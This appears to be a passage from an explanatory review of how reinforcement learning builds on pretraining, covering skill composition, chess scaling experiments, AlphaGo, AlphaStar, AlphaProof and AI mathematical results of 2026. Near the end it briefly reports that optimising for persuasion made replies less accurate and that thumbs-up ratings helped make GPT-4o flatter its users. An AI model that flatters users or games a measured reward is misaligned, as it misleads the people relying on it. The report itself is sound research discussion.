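Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to combine steps it already knows. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented operations on strings of letters, so the model could not have met the tasks in pretraining. For example, one operation might reverse a word and another might add an "x" to the end. Applying both in turn changes "cat" to "tacx".

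The model first learned the single operations. Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations then taught it to apply pairs it had not practised and longer chains. This ability also carried over to a different task for which the model had learned only the single skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to chain operations only when the training tasks required it. Reinforcement learning on single operations improved those operations but did not teach the model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same for mathematics, where models often solved more than 69 per cent of problems that needed one skill but usually failed when a problem needed two. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the single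 skills.

It is less clear whether the model must first see examples of how to combine skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) studies problems that chain calculations, each using the previous result. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations worked well if the model had already imitated solutions with two. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model knew how to do each calculation. Yuan and colleagues' model needed no such examples, possibly because its reinforcement learning included chains of only two operations. A model may sometimes complete these by chance and so earn its first rewards.

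The effect also appears in larger models and more ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way got 69 per cent right, compared with 40 per cent after reinforcement learning on the original, unpaired problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent.

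In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and recorded the structure of each solution. After reinforcement learning, the model reused familiar calculations in structures that had not appeared in training. Counting solved problems doesn't reveal this kind of learning very well. The model first learned structures that divide the work evenly and later learned long, lopsided ones, some of which remained difficult.

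Combination seems to have limits. In the *OMEGA* tests, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases when problems required a different strategy from the one practised.

### Both stages of training in chess

Large language models are pretrained on so much varied text that researchers can rarely tell which abilities came from it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, therefore ran every stage of training on chess, where they could control the data and check each move.

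Models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, were pretrained on games that people had played on Lichess. The longest runs used about 52 billion tokens, at four tokens per move. The models then had supervised fine-tuning on puzzles, with analysis written entirely in chess moves. To create the analysis, a pretrained model proposed several ways the game might continue. The fine-tuned models learned to write out such continuations and then choose the best one.

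In the last stage, the models were trained with GRPO on new puzzles. Each puzzle had a single correct line of play, and a model received a reward of 1 only if it found every move. The main experiments used models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, starting from early and late checkpoints in pretraining. The researchers then tested the models on separate puzzles of varying difficulty.

Models with a lower pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts human moves, strongly tended to score higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was 0.93 with little reinforcement learning and 0.99 with a lot. Learning to predict human moves prepared a model to find the best move, even though people often play bad ones.

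For puzzles of intermediate difficulty, Shen and colleagues summarise the results in a formula:

score = f(L) + g · (log₁₀ C − 20)

L is the pretraining loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations used for reinforcement learning. The first term is the predicted score at 10²⁰ operations, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. If g is 5 percentage points, raising C from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ adds 10 points.

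In the fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens increased the gain g by 1.6 to 1.9 points. More human data therefore gave a model both a better starting point and faster improvement afterwards. Predictions for a run left out of the fit were typically off by about 2 points. The formula applies only to the range tested, since a score can't keep rising forever.

They also looked for the best split of a fixed computation budget between the stages. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 per cent at a small budget to 32 per cent at a large one. At a small budget, stopping pretraining early left the model too weak for extra reinforcement learning to make up the difference. As the budget grew, further pretraining brought smaller improvements, so reinforcement learning became a better use of computation. The fitted formula gives a similar trend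 across larger models, with the best share for reinforcement learning rising from about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters to 28 per cent at 680 million.

These shares apply to success on the first attempt. In the larger models, pass@16 hardly changed during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining often raised it further. In the smallest of the four models, pass@16 rose sharply at first and then more slowly.

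### Rare good moves and common bad ones

Chess has few legal moves in any position, so Shen and colleagues could track the probability that a 50-million-parameter model gave each one. A lower sampling temperature accounted for only a little over half of the variation in the final probabilities, which suggests that reinforcement learning did more than make likely moves more likely.

On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the model's top three and became more likely. On hard puzzles, it was more common for the correct move to rise from a probability below 5 per cent into the top three, but also for it to stay outside the top three while the model's favourite wrong move gained probability. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95 per cent of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. Reinforcement learning eventually made the correct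 move the most likely, though another wrong move kept a substantial share.

These opposite changes can explain why pass@16 stays flat. Suppose the correct move has a 4 per cent chance in each of two puzzles, and training raises it to 60 per cent in one and lowers it to 0.5 per cent in the other. The average pass@1 rises from 4 to about 30 per cent, but the average pass@16 rises only from 48 to 54 per cent. The example also shows that a move with a probability below 5 per cent can still be within reach, since 16 samples would have found it about half the time before training.

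In their written analysis, the models also considered more and better alternatives, but they did not look further ahead and still had trouble with lines of more than five moves.

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on mathematical text. They applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion pretraining tokens. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted a better final result, and models with more pretraining improved faster.

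### Reinforcement learning after 4 billion tokens

The chess models always went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model needs that fine-tuning first, and how early in pretraining reinforcement learning can work. Its method left the pretraining objective unchanged, unlike the methods that reward a model for predicting text.

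The Harvard researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies during training. They then trained each copy with reinforcement learning alone, with fine-tuning on one written solution per problem, or with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

In a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 per cent. The model received no written solutions during reinforcement learning, only rewards for correct answers and a small reward for the right format. From 10 billion pretraining tokens onwards, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone did as well as a copy that had also been fine-tuned.

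A success rate of 2 per cent can be enough for reinforcement learning because the model gets many attempts at each problem. The researchers sampled 32 answers per problem. If each answer has a 2 per cent chance of being right, 48 per cent of these groups of 32 will contain at least one correct answer to learn from.

Early training was unreliable, however. Between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve while others that differed only in random seed succeeded, and the reported scores come from the successful runs. In one failed run, the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful one, so a developer would have noticed the failure only by testing on other problems.

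### Widening and narrowing

Reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, so it widened the range of problems the model could solve. When applied after fine-tuning, it still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model had already learned solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning mostly refined those instead of finding others. They attribute the narrowing that other researchers had reported largely to fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

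That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and the range of problems they could solve narrowed. But their base model could already solve about two-thirds of its competition problems in 256 attempts, so it had far more solvable problems to lose than a model early in its pretraining. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, while in Yue and colleagues' tests the base model often overtook the trained model only after tens or hundreds.

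Fine-tuning on written solutions can widen the range of problems a model can solve more than reinforcement learning does, if there are enough of them. The dataset had about 23 solutions per problem, and a model fine-tuned on all of them had a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than one trained by reinforcement learning. Few subjects have that many good solutions to each problem.

Fine-tuning lowered average scores on six general tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning barely changed them.

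### More data, a larger model, or both kinds of training at once

On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning alone did worse than fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues tried a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, pretrained on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher before and after reinforcement learning but did not gain more from it. They also added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining. This increased the gain substantially, and reinforcement learning alone now matched fine-tuning.

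Relevant data helped more than size, but more than a billion of the added tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems. Pretraining had therefore done some of the work of fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that a model can do without worked solutions.

The researchers also combined imitation and reinforcement learning in every training step. They computed one change to the weights from a batch of written solutions and another from a batch of the model's own answers, then applied the average of the two. They kept separate running statistics for setting the size of each kind of change, so that neither kind of training distorted the other's statistics.

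At every stage of pretraining tested, this method had the highest pass@32 of any that used one written solution per problem, and it preserved the model's general abilities. However, its pass@1 was lower than that of either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning alone, probably because imitation and reward conflicted again. The researchers gave both changes equal weight throughout, and gradually reducing the weight on imitation might recover some of the lost accuracy.

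### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how often the base model could already solve the test problems. If it solves most of them at least once in a few hundred attempts, reinforcement learning can make it succeed more often but can add few newly solved problems, and any problems it can no longer solve will lower the score. Yue and colleagues mostly worked in this range. The early GSM8K models and the models Yuan and colleagues trained on chains of operations had much more room to improve, and their training tasks were still easy enough to earn some rewards. A model that never produces a correct answer learns nothing unless it gets partial credit, the beginning of a solution, or a full worked solution.

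Longer training can shrink or expand the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues trained for longer on the same 2,000 problems, and the range shrank. ProRL trained for longer on varied tasks and repeatedly reset the reference model, and a few new problems became solvable. The variety of tasks seems a likely reason for the difference, because a model can't do well on many kinds of problem by repeating a few approaches. But these studies did not test variety separately from the resets.

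The answer also depends on what researchers count as new. A model that applies two known operations in an unfamiliar order has learned something useful, even if it was already likely to produce each step. Yue and colleagues' sceptical conclusion is convincing for the ordinary training they tested, but too broad for reinforcement learning in general. Pretraining seems to supply most of the steps, and in the chess study it also determined how quickly practice improved results.

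### What small models leave untested

The two studies that varied the amount of pretraining applied reinforcement learning only to models with up to 4 billion parameters. *Composition-RL* and Yue and colleagues' tests went up to about 30 billion, but they started from finished base models, so they can't show how the best split of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning changes with model size. In the chess study, reinforcement learning's best share of computation was still rising at the largest budgets, so it could level off at a third or go much higher.

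Those shares also measure arithmetic operations, not time or money. Generating answers one token at a time usually uses processors less efficiently than pretraining does, so a developer with a fixed number of processor hours might choose a different split.

Chess is simpler than language in ways that could affect the result. The chess models had a vocabulary of 81 tokens and needed no knowledge of the world, and their answer to every puzzle was checked exactly. The Harvard model worked with ordinary language, but its pretraining text contained far more mathematics than a typical collection of web pages, so 4 billion tokens might be far too few with less specialised text.

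Neither study tested how the skill of the people in the data limits the final result. Shen and colleagues' collection includes players rated from 800 to 3000, so even their weakest models had learned from some excellent games. To test this, they could pretrain one model only on weak players' games and another only on strong players' games, then give both the same reinforcement learning. The results would show whether reinforcement learning can make up for mediocre examples or whether the quality of the human data still matters even after a great deal of training.

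## Where has the combination exceeded human performance?

DeepMind trained one champion Go program partly on human games and its successor without any, so we can compare the two to see what the human games contributed. To compare Go with later cases, we need to know what human data each program used, where its reward came from, whether it could make new attempts during training, and how well people do at the same task.

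### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo started with about 30 million positions from 160,000 games that strong players had played on an internet server. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how a network first learned to predict the human move, and got it right 57 per cent of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this practice, it won more than 80 per cent of its games against the network that had only imitated people.

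The human games were enough to teach plausible moves, but too few to train a second network, which estimated who would win from a given position. The researchers first trained it on the human games alone, and it memorised their results because the 30 million positions came with only 160,000 results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, and the error was about 0.23 on both the training games and new ones.

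During play, AlphaGo used both networks to guide a search through possible continuations. The imitation network was better at proposing moves for this search than the stronger copy trained by self-play. The researchers suspected this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas self-play had concentrated the copy on a single best one.

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In the second game, it played a move that its imitation network gave a person about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. Sampling from that network would almost never have produced the move, but AlphaGo's search selected it because the positions likely to follow seemed favorable.

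Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, with only the rules of Go. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. Before each move, the program searches ahead using a neural network. The network then learns to predict both the moves the search chose and the winner of the game. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

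After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used much the same learning method but had started by learning from human games. Master also used some hand-designed features, so the human games may not explain all of the difference. In a more controlled test, the researchers trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

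Human games were therefore useful for getting started in Go but turned out to be unnecessary. Programs could learn without them because even two random players produce a winner, so an untrained program earns rewards from its first game and can easily play millions more.

### StarCraft from recordings alone

StarCraft II is a fast strategy game in which players see only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players, then trained by playing against many versions of itself. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that the final version placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players, while a version trained only by imitation placed above 84 per cent.

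*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) is a benchmark for learning without practice, using a selection of the millions of human games that Blizzard, the game's maker, has released. The paper tested imitation, an offline method with a critic, and an offline version of MuZero, which learns to predict how a game will develop and uses the predictions to plan. The best result was a 90 per cent win rate against the earlier AlphaStar imitation program.

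This is good evidence that a program can improve a great deal without playing new games during training. But the benchmark also included new imitation programs, so better networks and training may partly explain a win over the old one. The opponent was also a program, so the result doesn't show how the offline agent ranks among people. It probably plays better than most ranked players, since the program it beat already did, but that is far short of outperforming the best players in the recordings.

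### Learning to prove theorems

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that uses this check as its reward. The state is what the proof has established so far and what remains to be shown. An action is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof.

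Each tactic has a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into separate parts, only the part with the longest proof counts. For example, if a tactic leaves two parts that need 5 and 12 more tactics, the value before that tactic is −1 − 12 = −13.

AlphaProof's network, with 3 billion parameters, was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. It needed far more practice problems than people had ever formalised, so a version of Gemini, Google's language model, translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Even wrong translations were useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them.

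During reinforcement learning, AlphaProof's network proposed tactics and estimated how much of the proof remained, while a search tried the tactics in Lean. The proofs and disproofs that Lean verified became new training data. This took the equivalent of about 4,000 of Google's AI processors running for 20 days. The share of unfamiliar problems it solved rose steadily from its level after imitation. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30 per cent of the past Olympiad problems in the test set with 300 search steps. Earlier versions did not reach that level even with far more search.

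On the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training after receiving the problem, practising on simpler, more general or otherwise related versions that it generated itself. On two sets of difficult problems, this extra training raised the share solved by 15 percentage points compared with a search of 12 processor-hours per problem.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems in the 2024 competition for the best school-age mathematicians, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

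The conditions favoured the systems. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof went well beyond the proofs it had imitated, but it did not outperform the best contestants, let alone professional mathematicians.

### Problems that nobody had solved

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. In 2026, AI systems began to solve well-known problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

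In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points, among a given number in a plane, can be exactly a distance of 1 apart, a question from 1946 (OpenAI, 2026). In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. An imitator that always picks the most common answer would repeat that shared belief, but a valid disproof is correct no matter how many experts expected the opposite.

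In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The proof shows that, under the standard equations for fluid motion, a flow that starts smoothly can speed up without limit in a finite time. The following month, OpenAI released several hundred results at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems with results out of about 4,000 that the model attempted, and estimates that the computation cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result.

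One of these results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the mathematician Alexander Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered. This resembles stitching in that the model combined ideas that people had developed, but nobody has shown that it learned to do so by the methods that produce stitching in offline reinforcement learning.

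On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991, and completed a Lean version the next day. The conjecture says, roughly, that a wave can focus very intensely only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. It also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which mathematicians first proved in three dimensions in 2025. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the key was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. So at least some of these proofs contain new constructions as well as new combinations of known ideas.

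A person had a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which exceeds what people had achieved alone. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the day after the announcement.

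djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Finding a single counterexample might seem the easiest kind of result for a machine that can try many possibilities, but counterexamples made up only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

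### What the developers have disclosed

OpenAI has described how it used its models in more detail than how it trained them. It says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the model had been in training since 28 August and that newer versions replaced older ones during the work. The successful group had about 10,000 copies of the model working at once. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. They found the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started, and used roughly 130 billion tokens on this problem.

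People at OpenAI also steered the work. They told some groups to look for a proof and others for a disproof, passed useful findings between groups, and gave the agents the solution to a related problem that other agents had just solved. Two mathematicians had used OpenAI's products while working in the same area. OpenAI considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that their de-identified data helped to improve its models.

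A remark by the OpenAI researcher James Lee comes closer to describing the training. Lee tried a model on First Proof, a set of research problems, while the model was still being trained. A primary aim of the training was to make its thinking more rigorous. OpenAI reports that the model solved two problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued. The training clearly helped, but the remark doesn't cover what earned reward or what data the model learned from.

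In August, Claude raised a long-standing lower bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic describes the model as an unreleased research version and says it drew on decades of work by mathematicians. In their accounts, neither company says how much of its training was imitation, practice or learning from stored attempts, so we can't tell from the results which method produced the ability.

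### Beyond the data, but only with a check

| Case | Human data | Source of reward | New attempts in training | Result against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 160,000 games | Winning | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Winning | Yes | Beat the program that beat Lee Sedol 100–0 |
| AlphaStar Unplugged | A selection from millions of games | Winning the recorded game | No | Compared with a program |
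| AlphaProof | Text, proof steps and problems | Proofs checked by Lean | Yes | One point below gold, with AlphaGeometry 2 |
| Mathematics of 2026 | Human text and published research | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Solved problems that people had not |

Models that began from human data have gone beyond what people had achieved, in Go since 2016 and in research mathematics since 2026. Starting by imitating people therefore does not necessarily limit a system to their abilities.

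The table gives much less support to learning from a fixed dataset. The only program known to have trained without new attempts is the only one in the table without a result against people. AlphaGo's first value network, trained on human games alone, is a small piece of evidence against this approach, because it memorised its training data until new games were added. The mathematical models may have used offline methods in training, but they made an enormous number of new attempts while working on each problem.

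All the clear successes also come from tasks where success can be checked reliably. The rules of Go determine the winner, and Lean accepts only valid proofs. Without such a check, a system that makes thousands of attempts cannot reliably pick out the few that worked. Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean certificate. By 10 October, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others.

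Even in mathematics, the check covers only part of what people want from a proof. Programs can't yet check whether an explanation is illuminating as reliably as Lean checks whether a proof is valid. Lean confirms that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, but Alpöge released no version for people to read. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he puts the written argument at 60,000 pages and guesses that most of it is unnecessary. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its own manuscripts "raw research data" and says that it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

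Language models have outperformed human experts at persuasion in written conversation. Persuasion is easy to measure by changes of opinion. But choosing replies for their persuasive effect made the replies less accurate, so success on the measured part of a task doesn't guarantee success on the rest.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, generalize from cases like these in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that developers have almost used up the best human data, and that this data by definition doesn't contain new theorems, technologies or scientific discoveries. They conclude that future systems should learn mostly from their own interaction with the world.

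Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on a person's judgement of an action before its effects are known. Suppose a support bot gives advice that would fix a router, but a rater marks it down because it looks odd. A bot trained on such ratings can't learn solutions that its raters fail to appreciate. A reward based on whether the router works afterwards, which Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward, doesn't have this limit.

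AlphaGo Zero is the strongest case for Silver and Sutton's view, because it did not need human games. They also cite AlphaProof, which by their account started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more. AlphaProof supports their claim that practice is valuable, but it also shows how much practice can depend on human data. Hubert and colleagues call pretraining an essential foundation, and the statements AlphaProof practised on came from about a million problems in ordinary language. This dependence limits how far the example of Go extends, but it does not refute Silver and Sutton's argument, which allows for human data as a starting point.

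The mathematical results of 2026 fit their prediction that systems would make discoveries beyond the human record. These results don't show that the record had run out of useful material, since the quasi-Riemann proof needed ideas already in it. Because the training is undisclosed, we also can't credit the results to learning from experience in their sense, even though the agents clearly used trial and error on the problems.

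For tasks without a checker, Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on measurements, such as exam results or a person's heart rate, which users could help choose and correct. This is difficult because rewards based on real people's reactions can still encourage bad behavior, as when thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter its users.

In Levine's argument for combining data with optimisation, human data have a more lasting role as the source of a system's knowledge about the world and the people in it. AlphaProof fits this argument well, since it needed imitation to start and reinforcement learning to get far beyond what it had imitated. AlphaGo Zero shows that human data are unnecessary when a program has the exact rules and can play as many games as necessary.

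The offline part of Levine's proposal has weaker support. *AlphaStar Unplugged* is the closest test among these cases, because StarCraft has hidden information, an opponent who reacts and a large record of human behaviour. Offline training beat imitation there, as Levine would expect, but it was not shown to beat the best human players. The tutoring and customer support programs he had in mind can't be trained the way AlphaGo Zero was, because nobody can write down exact rules for how a pupil or customer will respond.
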